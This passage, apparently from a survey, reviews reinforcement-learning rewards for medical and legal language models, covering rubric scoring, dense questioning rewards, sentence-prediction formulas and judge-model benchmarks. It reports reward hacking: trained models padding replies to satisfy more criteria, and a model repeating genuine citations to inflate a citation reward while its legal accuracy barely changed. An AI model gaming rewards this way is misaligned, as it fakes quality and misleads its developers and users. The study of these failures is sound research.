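ORBIT's gains were uneven. After training on 28,000 dialogues, the model's score rose from 0.8 to 48.9 for completeness, from 0 to 31.3 for awareness of context and from 24.1 to 38.1 for accuracy, but fell from 57.5 to 42.1 for communication quality. In one run on the smaller dataset, the average reply grew from about 560 tokens early in training to 2,288 at the end. Wang and colleagues argue, fairly, that missing a warning sign is much worse than being wordy. For the new parent with mood swings, the trained model added advice about self-harm that the original model had left out.

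Ye and colleagues saw the same pattern. Replies grew until they reached the length limit, and communication quality declined. But the overall score kept rising after that, so length can't explain the whole gain.

Zhu and colleagues found more direct evidence of padding. With yes-or-no marking, their models earned higher training rewards than with the three-way marks, but did worse on average across six medical benchmarks. They also wrote longer replies, averaging 5,223 tokens near the end of training, compared with 4,738 when errors were penalised. A reply that mentions more topics can meet more criteria, and under yes-or-no marking a false statement scores no lower than an omission.

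The penalty works only when the judge detects the error. One of Zhu and colleagues' training questions asked for a radiation dose rate, and the correct answer was 2.14 millirem per hour. One reply included a needless multiplication by 3,600 and gave an answer of about 7,690. The judge marked all seven criteria as met, including the one that required 2.14, and gave the reply full reward. The same judge model detected the mistake when it compared this reply with a correct one.

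Training can also raise a model's HealthBench score without improving its medical knowledge much. On HealthBench Hard, the ConRub-Med model beat all three models that had proposed its criteria, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 16.0. But on the difficult exam questions of MedXpertQA, it scored 17.0%, barely more than before training, while Gemini scored 46.2%. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, gained 24 points on HealthBench Hard from the same training and lost 5 on MedXpertQA. The training evidently changed the models' replies to patients much more than their medical knowledge. That may still be valuable, because a model's knowledge of when chest pain is an emergency helps a patient only if the reply mentions it.

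### What clinicians confirmed

None of the four experiments had clinicians compare replies from before and after training. In Wang and colleagues' study, a physician considered 90.7% of the criteria for 60 cases clinically meaningful. The physician also agreed with one of the judge models on 79.6% of verdicts, but the replies in that test came from another model. In Zhu and colleagues' study, two medical experts rated 99.3% of the three-model criteria as clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of the criteria from a single model.

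These checks make it more plausible that the reward favors better answers. They can't establish that patients would get better advice, because a reply can satisfy sensible criteria and still be hard to use. In the medical experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, judges without the criteria mostly preferred the untrained model's replies. Physicians could make the same comparison without knowing which model wrote each reply.

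### Rewarding the questions a model asks

In a real consultation, a doctor also has to decide what to ask. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, from November 2026, studies this with three simulated tasks: renewing a prescription, investigating chest or abdominal pain, and adjusting the dose of a blood thinner. The model, MedGemma-4B, starts with an incomplete case, can request one finding at a time, and must then choose an action. The simulator stores how ill the patient is, so it can score the choice exactly.

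The outcome reward is

reward = value of the chosen action − 0.03 × number of questions

The researchers set the values by hand. In one emergency, the best strategy asks four questions, each of which subtracts 0.03, and starts emergency treatment, which scores 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83. A model trained on the outcome reward most often asked one question and admitted the patient without emergency treatment, scoring 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17. This strategy does well enough on average because emergencies are rare and a middling action does reasonably well on common cases.

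The alternative is a dense reward, which gives the model credit along the way. After each answer, the program updates the probability p of each possible level of illness and calculates the remaining uncertainty, or entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

training reward = outcome reward + λ × total fall in H

If an answer changes the probabilities of two possible states from 50% each to 90% and 10%, entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.325. With λ = 0.2, the reward for asking the question is 0.074, which exceeds the 0.03 penalty. With λ = 0.03, the reward is only 0.011, so asking still lowers the model's total reward.

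The table shows results for chest and abdominal pain. The researchers tested every model on the outcome reward, without the extra credit. The figures for the trained models are averages over three runs.

| Model | Average reward | Reward on high-risk cases | Moderate-risk cases with a near-optimal result in 12 tries | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
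| Outcome reward | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
| Dense reward | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |

Outcome training raised the average reward but made the model worse on high-risk patients. The dense reward avoided most of that harm but left the model no safer on those patients than before training. The test set contained only two high-risk cases, so these results are weak evidence. The improvement on the 35 moderate-risk cases is stronger evidence. Even with the dense reward, the model asked about half as many questions as the best strategy, which averaged 3.9.

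The dense reward did not protect patients in every task. For prescriptions, the model earned 0.195 on high-risk cases after initial training on good example conversations. Reinforcement learning then cut this to 0.032 with the outcome reward and 0.043 with the dense one, even though average reward rose with both. For the blood thinner, too much credit led to unnecessary questions. The model asked 1.2 questions per case with λ = 0.03 and 4.1 with λ = 0.2, while the best strategy needed about 2.8.

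The dense reward would also be harder to build in a clinic than in the simulator. Calculating the entropy requires the probability of every finding at every level of illness, and the researchers knew these probabilities because they had chosen them. A developer working with real patients would have to estimate them, and the model could learn to exploit any errors.

### When there is a confirmed diagnosis

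Diagnosis is easier to reward than advice because many cases end with a confirmed answer. Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnoses simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, and Microsoft published a study of it in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

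These results are strong evidence of what the whole system can do, but they don't show which part of it is responsible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* describes the original MAI-DxO as a way of organising an existing model's questions and tests without changing its parameters. The 83% therefore reflects both the underlying model's general training and the procedure Microsoft built around it. Reinforcement learning may have contributed a great deal or very little. To find out, researchers would have to run the same procedure on the same cases with two versions of one model, from before and after reinforcement learning. A comparison with physicians can't replace that test, because physicians differ from the model in many ways besides reinforcement learning.

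The size of the lead also depends on how the comparison is set up. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that an earlier version of the system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of journal cases, more than four times the physicians' rate. The physicians' rate was therefore about 21% or less, compared with 36% in the later study, while the system's score hardly changed.

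A developer could train a model by rewarding it for matching a confirmed diagnosis and using criteria to score everything else a good consultation involves. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites an experiment in which combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone.

### Patient outcomes as a reward

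The most meaningful reward would be based on whether the patient got better. Padding an answer can raise its score on a list of criteria, but it would not raise this reward. However, a sore throat takes days to clear up, and it takes years to learn whether a cancer treatment worked. By then the developer may have replaced the model.

Outcomes also depend on how ill patients already were. Suppose a model sends every seriously ill patient to hospital and tells everyone else to rest at home. Of the seriously ill, 80% recover with hospital care, and only 60% would have recovered without it. Of the others, 99% recover wherever they are. In the records, hospital advice has an 80% success rate and home advice 99%. A reward of 1 for each recovery would make sending fewer people to hospital look better, although more patients would die as a result.

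GRPO would avoid this bias if it could compare several replies to the same patient, but a real patient can follow only one, so researchers never learn what would have happened after the others. They can adjust for age, symptoms and medical history, but the adjustment fails if the records omit something that affected both the advice and the recovery. Patients also ignore good advice and recover despite bad advice, so a single outcome is weak evidence about the reply. Reinforcement learning also samples varied replies, which would mean deliberately giving some patients worse advice.

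Patient outcomes are more practical for testing a finished model than for training one. Researchers could randomly assign patients to receive clinician-reviewed advice from the model before or after training, then compare recovery rates. Random assignment removes the bias from illness severity, but detecting a small improvement takes many patients. If 95% of patients recover with the old model and 96% with the new one, a trial needs about 6,700 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

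## Rewarding predictions of statutes, charges and sentences

Courts record their decisions, so developers can use millions of finished cases to reward legal predictions. Given the facts of a criminal case, a model can predict the applicable statute, the charge and the prison term, and a program can compare all three with the court's decision. Prison terms are the hardest to check because judges often disagree about them. If reinforcement learning depends on checkable answers, it should help less with prison terms than with statutes and charges.

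### Three rewards from one judgment

*JPO* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Juris Policy Optimization, a training method with separate rewards for predicting the statute, charge and sentence. In one case, two neighbours argued over drainage pipes, and the defendant pushed the victim, who fell and broke a leg. The court applied Article 234 of China's Criminal Law, convicted the defendant of intentional injury and imposed 12 months in prison. The model named the right article and charge but predicted 10 months.

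The reward for statutes is

statute reward = precision × recall

If the court applied two articles and the model names three, including both of those, precision is 2/3, recall is 2/2 and the reward is 0.67. Naming only one of the two would earn 1 × 1/2 = 0.50. The formula also discourages long lists. If the court applied a single article, naming it along with four wrong ones earns 0.20.

The reward for charges uses the same formula. The average case involves 1.04 articles and 1.02 charges, so a model that names one of each usually earns either 1 or 0.

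For sentences, an exact match would treat 10 months as no better than 10 years. Kang and colleagues give partial credit instead:

sentence reward = exp(−3 × |predicted term − actual term| / actual term)

| Predicted term, when the court imposed 12 months | Reward |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.00 |
| 10 months | 0.61 |
| 9 months | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.22 |
| 24 months | 0.05 |

When judges disagree, this reward can favour predicting shorter sentences, because its formula divides the error by the actual sentence. Suppose that, on the same facts, half of all judges would impose 6 months and half 12. Always predicting 6 months scores 0.61 on average, always predicting 12 scores 0.52, and always predicting 9 scores only 0.35. Even the best prediction averages only 0.61, so disagreement among judges limits the score regardless of the model's legal knowledge.

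The three predictions and a check of the layout make up 75% of the total reward. Another 6% is for writing out four steps (facts, statute, charge and sentence), and 19% is for consistency between the steps. As part of the consistency check, a prison term earns more if courts in the training data often imposed similar terms for that charge.

### Gains for each prediction

In training, a model first learned to imitate reasoning that a larger model had written for about 240,000 cases after seeing each judgment. It then went through reinforcement learning on 9,691 cases. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on about 20,000 test cases. Statute and charge scores are F1, and the sentence score uses the same formula as the reward.

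| Training | Statutes | Charges | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.451 | 0.382 | 0.114 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.782 | 0.744 | 0.295 |
| Imitation only | 0.873 | 0.847 | 0.391 |
| Imitation, then a reward for outcomes only | 0.896 | 0.869 | 0.454 |
| Imitation, then the full JPO method | 0.929 | 0.921 | 0.536 |

After imitation, the full method added 5.6 points for statutes, 7.4 for charges and 14.5 for sentences. Sentences, the least checkable of the three, gained the most points but also had the most room to improve. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, their gain was the smallest, at 24%, compared with 44% for statutes and 48% for charges.

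Neither comparison settles the question, because F1 scores and sentence scores are in different units. The sentence score also depends on the choice of 3 in its formula. With 1 instead, the imitation-trained model would score 0.613 rather than 0.391, and with 5 it would score 0.305. The improvement from 0.391 to 0.536 corresponds to reducing the error from 31% of the actual term in every case to 21%.

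Expert ratings put all three predictions on one scale. Kang and colleagues had three legal experts rate a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on 800 cases, without telling them which version of the model had written it. After training, the share of steps they found satisfactory rose from 66% to 81% for statutes, from 59% to 77% for charges and from 47% to 70% for sentences. The share of unsatisfactory steps fell by 44%, 44% and 43% respectively, so on this measure sentence predictions improved about as much as the more checkable ones. Experts can accept a well-argued sentence that differs from the court's, so the lower sentence score may partly reflect disagreement with individual judges.

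Another test suggests the model did more than write better explanations. Legal collaborators edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. The trained model changed its answer in the legally expected direction 83% of the time, compared with 61% after imitation training alone.

### Rival explanations

The three predictions differ in how checkable they are, but also in starting accuracy, the number of possible answers and how noisy the labels are.

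Starting accuracy affects how much reinforcement learning helps. When Kang and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, reinforcement learning added 33 points for statutes, 36 for charges and 18 for sentences. Sentences gained the least without imitation but the most after it. Checkability can't explain this reversal, because the court decisions were the same and equally checkable in both cases.

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report a similar result with a different model in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*. Their reinforcement-learning stage raised the charge score from 0.613 to 0.666 on the LawBench benchmark. On ChJGBench, another Chinese benchmark, the charge score stayed at about 0.97, which left almost no room for improvement.

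**The number of possible answers** can't explain much of the difference between statutes and charges, because Kang and colleagues' dataset has 176 statutes and 192 charges. It could matter for sentences, which can be any number of months. Researchers could test this by grouping prison terms into a few bands, or charges into a few families, then retraining.

**Label noise** is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. In *LegalEvolver*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search legal databases before predicting a judgment. It got 22.1% of prison terms right in cases with one defendant and 25.6% in cases with several. TopJudge, a small neural classifier from 2018, got about 20% right in both. Such similar results from such different methods suggest that much of a sentence can't be predicted from the case description. Judges may disagree, or the description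 may leave out facts that influenced them. Asking several judges to sentence the same case files would show how much of the error comes from disagreement, but none of these experiments did that.

Yang and colleagues' gains also differ from those in Kang and colleagues' experiment. Between the imitation stage and the final model, prison-term accuracy rose by about 2 points, both in cases with one defendant and in cases with several. Statute accuracy rose by 2.2 points with one defendant and 5.1 with several, and charge accuracy by 2.8 and 4.8. Yang and colleagues count a predicted term as either right or wrong, so changing a prediction from 20 months to 13 when the court imposed 12 doesn't raise their accuracy score, but it does raise the sentence score in *JPO*.

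### What reinforcement learning adds to imitation

Yang and colleagues also tested how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Their reward combines agreement with the court's decision, a layout check and a judge model's rating of each search. For example, if a defendant borrows a phone and runs off with it, a search for the elements of fraud gets a low rating. A search about whether the victim meant to hand over the phone for good is better, because that separates theft from fraud. Removing GRPO altogether lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and F1 by 1.5 in cases with one defendant, and by 4.0 and 4.3 in cases with several. Across both datasets and measures, imitation and reinforcement learning together added 14.3 points on average, of which reinforcement learning contributed 3.0.

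In *Unilaw-R1*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used exam questions instead of court decisions. Most of the reward came from choosing the correct options, and a small part came from a judge model's rating of the legal reasoning. Reinforcement learning on 8,000 questions added about 2 points on each of three benchmarks. Two of these include tasks other than exam questions, so the gains are modest evidence of transfer within law. Having other agents criticise and revise the answers, with no further training, added slightly more.

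LegalΔ adds a reward for the information that a chain of thought contributes to the answer. Kang and colleagues applied it to their imitation-trained 3-billion-parameter model, where it did better than an outcome-only reward but worse than JPO.

The table shows the effect of the reinforcement-learning stage. The rows use different tests, so scores are comparable only within a row, except for those of LegalΔ and JPO, which share a test and a starting point.

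| System | Starting model | What earns reward | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilaw-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Exam answer, layout, legal reasoning | 48.0 | 50.4 |
| LegalΔ | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Correct answer, information from reasoning | 70.4 | 75.5 |
| JPO | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Court's decision, layout, steps, consistency | 70.4 | 79.5 |
| LegalEvolver, one defendant | Qwen3-8B | Court's decision, layout, searches | 58.8 | 61.2 |
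| LegalEvolver, several defendants | Qwen3-8B | Court's decision, layout, searches | 61.3 | 65.2 |
| Signal balancing | Qwen3-8B | Task scores, one extra check at a time | 76.7 | 77.9 |

During imitation, Hu and colleagues' signal balancing method gives the short final answer as much weight as the long reasoning before it. During reinforcement learning, the reward always includes the task scores and adds one of six extra checks at a time. When progress stalls, the program returns to the best version of the model and switches to the next check. GRPO on the task scores alone raised the average only from 76.67 to 76.84, and using all six checks at once gave 76.71, so most of the benefit came from how the researchers scheduled the checks.

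Checkable labels may still matter despite the small gains from reinforcement learning. Developers had already used court decisions in the imitation stages, either by showing them to the model that wrote the reasoning or by using them to discard reasoning that led to the wrong answer. This left less for the model to learn during reinforcement learning.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LegalOne*, trained their models even more extensively before reinforcement learning, first on about 100 billion tokens, 60% of them from legal material, and then on worked examples of legal reasoning. They then applied a five-stage reinforcement-learning curriculum that moves from memorisation through understanding to reasoning. The finished models outperform much larger general-purpose ones, but that comparison reflects the whole training process, not reinforcement learning alone. Testing whether the order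 of the five stages matters would require training on the same tasks in a random order.

### Seven trained tasks and six unfamiliar exams

LegalSearch-R1 is a better test of how gains vary between tasks, because it is one model trained on seven tasks at once. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 512 questions per task. The model could search the web and a database of Chinese statutes. All rewards were 1 or 0.

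The table gives test scores in percent. DeepPlanner is a research agent that Fan and colleagues trained from the same model on the same legal data, but without the statute database.

| Task | What earned the reward | Untrained, no search | DeepPlanner | LegalSearch-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting a statute | Near-identical text | 36.4 | 54.0 | 96.7 |
| Naming the statute | Exact match | 68.8 | 75.0 | 87.5 |
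| Naming the charge | Exact match, in any order | 40.6 | 36.7 | 62.5 |
| Prison term | Exact match | 9.4 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Legal knowledge | Exact match | 35.9 | 39.8 | 50.0 |
| Case analysis | Exact match | 31.3 | 35.2 | 46.1 |
| Legal consultation | Judge model's approval | 14.8 | 20.3 | 35.2 |

Predictions of prison terms improved least, with five more correct answers on the 128 test questions that each task has. Consultation improved by 20 points even though its reward came from a judge model, so the size of the gains doesn't depend only on how checkable the answers are.

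The exact-match reward may itself have limited the gains on prison terms, since the way a developer writes the check can make a task look untrainable. If a model is right 9.4% of the time on every question, a group of eight sampled answers contains no correct one in about 45% of cases, and GRPO gets no training signal from those groups. *JPO* avoids this by giving closer predictions a higher reward, so 10 months scores better than 6 when the court imposed 12.

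Some of the improvement also comes from search tools, which the untrained model did not have. The statute database probably explains most of the gain in recitation, where the model only has to find the right text and copy it.

The applicable law depends on the date of the case. In one inheritance dispute from 2001–2004, the law at the time did not allow a recorded will to override a notarised one. China's Civil Code changed that in 2021, and systems that applied the current law reached the wrong answer. During training, the number of LegalSearch-R1's searches that included dates rose from about 100 to more than 250, although no reward was specifically tied to dates. A verifier with an outdated reference answer would have reinforced the opposite habit.

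Fan and colleagues also tested the model on six sets of multiple-choice exam questions that it had not trained on, including accountancy, patent and judicial exams. It averaged 63.7%, compared with 53.9% for DeepPlanner and 66.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger general-purpose model. The training included multiple-choice legal questions, so this is transfer to new subjects more than to a new kind of task. Some of the lead over DeepPlanner may come from the statute database. Testing the same model with the same tools before training would separate the effect of training from that of the database.

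### A citation check that a model learned to game

One of Hu and colleagues' extra checks concerns invented statutes, a well-known fault of language models. The reward is

citation reward = number of genuine citations / number of all citations

A response with two genuine citations and one invented statute receives a reward of 0.67. Repeating the genuine citations until there are 11 raises the reward to 11/12 = 0.92, even though the response still cites the invented statute.

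Hu and colleagues kept the citation reward on throughout a GRPO run. It rose from 0.542 to 0.934, while the score for applying the right statutes barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669. The average response went from about 3 citations to 12 and mentioned each correct statute almost five times. When they used the method that drops a check once progress stalls, responses averaged about 4 citations and the statute score reached 0.681.

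The fault was in the reward formula, so this result could occur even if the program checked every citation correctly. Counting each distinct statute once would remove the benefit of repetition. Precision times recall is also harder to inflate, because it compares the set of predicted articles with the set the court applied.

### The court's decision as the right answer

Reference answers taken from court decisions can be incomplete. Hu and colleagues describe a case of illegal petrol sales in which the reference answer lists five articles. Their model named four of them and also Article 52, which governs fines. The court had imposed a fine, and the researchers consider the citation correct, but the reference answer omits it. Under the statute reward in *JPO*, the model would earn 4/5 × 4/5 = 0.64. Without the correct extra article, it would earn 4/4 × 4/5 = 0.80. A model trained on many such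 labels would learn to omit relevant articles that courts do not cite.

The more serious problem is that the reward trains a model to reproduce what courts do, including what they do wrong. Kang and colleagues warn that public judgments may contain historical biases, and Yang and colleagues warn that predictions can inherit errors and social biases from the data.

Suppose courts give local defendants 9 months and outsiders 12 for the same offence, and each group makes up half the defendants. Under the sentence reward, a model that predicts 9 months for everyone would score 0.74 on average. A model that infers from the case description who is an outsider, and predicts 9 months for locals and 12 for outsiders, would score 1.00. The reward would therefore train the model to discriminate exactly as the courts do. A bonus for terms that are common for the charge would not reliably correct this,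 since the same courts' sentences determine which terms are common.

One reply is that a main purpose of legal advice is to predict what courts will do. A client deciding whether to plead guilty wants to know what sentence to expect from this court, not from an ideal one. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, defined the law in 1897 as predictions of what courts will in fact do. On this view, a model that learns that one court is unusually harsh has learned something a good local lawyer would know.

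The reply is convincing for a defence lawyer, who can use the prediction to prepare a client or argue for a lighter sentence. It is much less convincing for a judge, because a judge who follows the prediction repeats the disparity, and the new judgment may then become a training label for the next model.

These labels cover only part of the work of giving legal advice. Kang and colleagues take the facts from the judgment, where the court has already decided which version of events to believe. As with a medical exam question, the model doesn't have to establish the facts. A lawyer might have to, because the neighbour who pushed the victim might have come in claiming self-defence, with no medical report or witnesses. Court records also can't show whether a different argument would have led to a lighter sentence, so a model can't learn from this reward to find such an argument.

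### Evidence from one legal system

Almost all of this evidence comes from Chinese statutory law. Chinese criminal law suits this kind of reward unusually well because the applicable provisions form a short, numbered list. The database that Yang and colleagues' model searched contains 491 criminal-law articles. Fan and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to common-law systems, which rely more on precedent. An American lawyer may need to explain why one earlier case should control and another should not, and that explanation can't be reduced to a short label.

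Hu and colleagues report a partial exception. On questions about judicial ethics in New York, imitation raised accuracy from 59.6% to 62.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 68.8%. But they had prepared separate training data for case law, so the gain did not transfer from training on Chinese statutes. Also, none of their American tasks involves predicting a charge or a sentence.

The Chinese cases are also fairly simple, since *JPO*'s training data includes only cases with one defendant. When Kang and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model on cases with several defendants, its charge score fell from 0.928 to 0.724 and its sentence score from 0.551 to 0.351. It still beat the imitation-trained version by about 8 points on charges and 10 on sentences, so the advantage from reinforcement learning carried over to harder cases.

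## Judging open-ended legal analysis

A legal essay can't be checked against a court record, so someone has to read the argument and judge how good it is. Graders usually ask whether the writer found the legal issue in the facts, stated the right rule, applied it to those facts and answered the arguments on the other side. The statement of the rule is fairly easy to check, much like the name of a statute. The rest is harder to check because competent lawyers who know the same law can reach different answers.

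*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a law exam at the University of Zurich. A and B live in Switzerland, and C lives in France. Their contract sends disputes either to arbitration in Switzerland or to French courts. B wants to start arbitration against A, and the question is whether Switzerland's statute on private international law governs the arbitration clause's validity.

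The relevant chapter applies only if the arbitration has its seat in Switzerland and at least one party lives abroad. According to the professor's reference answer, naming a whole country may be too vague to fix a seat, and lawyers disagree about how to fill the gap. They also disagree about who counts as a party. Switzerland's highest court counted only the people in the arbitration, A and B, so the chapter did not apply. Counting everyone who signed the contract would include C and meet the condition about living abroad. A revision of the statute that took effect in 2021 counts all the signatories, so a grader who follows the reference answer today would mark down a correct essay.

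### LEXam's questions and judges

LEXam contains questions from 340 exams in 116 Zurich law courses, set between 2016 and 2023. There are 2,841 open questions and 4,696 multiple-choice questions, in English and German. Three judge models (GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3) compare each essay with the professor's answer and score it from 0 to 1. Where the professor marked a point as open, the judges must accept sound arguments either way. Only the lowest score counts:

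essay score = 100 × min(GPT-4o's score, Qwen3-32B's score, DeepSeek-V3's score)

Taking the lowest of the judges' scores limits the effect of a generous judge. Qwen3-32B gave its own essays 56.7 on average, while GPT-4o gave them 45.6 and DeepSeek-V3 gave them 44.9. The average of the lowest scores was 40.0. The choice of judge can also change the ranking. With GPT-4o as the only judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than GPT-5, 82.2 to 78.1, but under the lowest-score method GPT-5 scored higher, 70.2 to 67.4.

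To validate the method, three lawyers on the research team each scored the same 50 answers from 0 to 10, which took each of them about 10 hours. The average correlation between two lawyers' scores was 0.70, and the average difference was 1.95 points. Fan and colleagues then compared each lawyer's scores and the judges' scores with the average of the other two lawyers' scores. The judges' score was closer to that average on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers in the three comparisons.

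That is a good result, but the standard is low when experts disagree this much. A judge that gave every answer 3 out of 10 would have won 51% of these comparisons, against 71% for the three models. The lawyers were also told not to penalise sound points missing from the reference answer, whereas the judges were told to generally penalise extra points unless certain they were correct and relevant. Training on the judges' scores could teach a model to leave out good arguments that the professor hadn't thought of.

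### Essay and multiple-choice scores

The table shows results for models that answered both kinds of question. The essay scores are out of date, since most of the models are from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Type | Essay score out of 100 | Accuracy with four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 70.2 | 62.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reasoning | 62.8 | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Conventional | 57.5 | 54.4% |
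| GPT-4.1-mini | Conventional | 54.6 | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Conventional | 42.6 | 41.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Reasoning | 32.1 | 40.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Conventional | 10.0 | 24.0% |

The two columns use different scales. Llama's 24% on multiple choice is what guessing would produce, while a worthless essay scores 0, and only essays earn partial credit. The essay score also depends on who judges, and GPT-5's would be 78.1 if GPT-4o were the only judge. So GPT-5's higher number for essays doesn't mean it's better at essays than at multiple choice, and a 5-point gain in one column isn't comparable to the same gain in the other.

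Reasoning models lead both columns, but companies build their models differently in many ways, so DeepSeek's models allow a closer comparison. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, but R1 had much more reinforcement learning on reasoning. On essays, R1 scored 55.9 and V3 52.5. The later DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 56.5 with its reasoning mode on and 56.0 with it off. Reasoning evidently added little to these essay scores, although a limit of 8,192 tokens for reasoning and answer together may have lowered some models' scores.

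LEXam's newest scores, from early 2026, cover only multiple-choice questions with 16 options. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 52.4%, compared with about 6% for guessing. Other legal tests have become too easy to separate the best models. Claude Fable 5 leads the October 2026 leaderboard of Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), which covers short legal tasks, with 88.6%, and the top eleven models are within 2 points of one another.

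### From 4 options to 32

Fan and colleagues also gave seven models the same 385 questions on Swiss law with different numbers of answer options. Each question has five statements, and each option is a combination of them, such as "only the first and third are correct".

| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 51.6% | 45.2% | 35.6% |
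| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60.9% | 48.6% | 40.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6% | 36.1% | 28.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0% | 42.3% | 33.2% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.5% | 44.1% | 36.9% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 36.4% | 22.6% | 21.8% |
| o3-mini | 50.0% | 33.5% | 24.5% | 17.0% |

These falls have a simpler explanation than the guessing and reliance on spurious cues that the researchers see in them. The longest list contains all 2^5 = 32 combinations of the five statements, so it offers no clues, and a model has to judge every statement correctly, as on the altered Polish medical exams. If the model has an independent chance p of being right on each statement, its accuracy is p^5, and Gemini's 35.6% implies that p is about 0.81.

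If a model with that p chose the listed option closest to its own five verdicts, it would score about 71%, 56%, 44% and 36% on the four lists, close to Gemini's actual results. The short list helps because when a model misjudges one statement, the right combination is often still the closest option. This contributes to the exploitation gap without any special skill at test-taking. Something else may also have helped DeepSeek-V3, which scored 59% with four options, compared with the 52% that the same calculation predicts.

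The number of options also affects what the test shows about training. R1 did no better than V3 with four options but was 9 points ahead with 32.

### Japanese bar-exam essays

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had law-faculty experts grade every essay written by GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus. Each model answered 21 questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams under three conditions: with the question alone, with sample answers added, and with both sample answers and the relevant statutes.

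The 189 essays averaged 25.6 out of 100. In the real exam, a score below 25 is an automatic fail. No essay was excellent, 5.3% were good and 9.0% were adequate. Sample answers mostly improved the essays' form. Among essays with comments, the share criticized for formatting fell from 28% to 6%, while the share criticized for weak application of the law to the facts fell only from 36% to 31%. Adding the statutes raised Claude's average from 30.4 to 37.1 but raised the other two models' averages by only about a point.

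Given only the question, o3 scored 29.8 and GPT-4o scored 16.2. o3 made 681 references to statutes and precedents, of which 35% were false, while GPT-4o made 103, of which 12% were false. Across all the essays, 15% of references to statutes and 67% of references to precedents were false. A judge model that doesn't look up citations could easily reward an essay for citing authorities that don't exist.

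All three models are old, so these scores are weak evidence about current models. Each subject also had only one grader. The essays by o3 averaged about 49 in constitutional law and 14 in civil law, and a strict civil-law grader could account for some of that difference. Scores from different essay tests aren't comparable, just as essay scores aren't comparable with multiple-choice scores. GPT-4o averaged 17 on this test and 56.9 on LEXam, which used different questions and graders.

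### Long reasoning and the five-statement question

*XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 171 out of 175 on the multiple-choice part of the 2026 Japanese bar exam, where successful human candidates averaged 126.2. Shin's own model, also called XLaw-JP-27B, is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. It scored 130 by searching Japanese statutes and court decisions and taking a vote over four attempts.

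During development, Shin tested whether the underlying model, Qwen3.8-27B, did better when it reasoned at length before answering. The correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones rose from 0.606 to 0.710 on single true-or-false statements, but its score fell from 88 to 58 on the 2026 exam, where many questions have several statements.

The model lost points mostly because it ran out of tokens. It spent 14,000 to 15,000 tokens on a question with several statements, and the 16,000-token limit cut off 27% of its answers, which scored zero. If those answers had done as well as the others, the score would have been about 79. The remaining 9-point loss is smaller than the 10 to 16 points by which two runs of the same system can differ. A larger token budget might therefore remove the harm, but it would add to the cost of reasoning, which was already five to ten times as high.

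XLaw-JP-27B also provides a small test of transfer. Shin fine-tuned the model on 150 of its own exam answers that matched the official key, along with 91 contract reviews. This is imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but it still used the official key to select the exam answers. Average exam scores rose by 3 points on the 2024 paper and 8 on the 2026 paper. On contract review, the model's coverage of the important points in the lawyers' commentary fell from 24% to 22%, and its drafting score also fell slightly. Claude Opus 5.5, which had an almost perfect exam score, covered only 47.5% of those points, although it was also the grader.

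### Using a judge as the reward

A judge that can rank finished models may still be too crude to train one. GRPO compares several answers to the same question, so a judge used in training should be tested on whether it can pick the better of two. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, where random guessing would be right half the time. Annotators wrote criteria for each task, a program or a model scored the answers, and a person then confirmed which answer in each pair was better.

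The table shows the percentage of pairs that two judges got right, with and without a reference answer.

| Task level | Example | Claude Opus 4.7 | With reference | Qwen3-14B | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Reciting a statute | 91.8 | 94.9 | 76.6 | 90.7 |
| Understanding | Extracting a timeline | 81.4 | 90.1 | 70.4 | 82.5 |
| Analysis | Weighing evidence | 87.0 | 89.0 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
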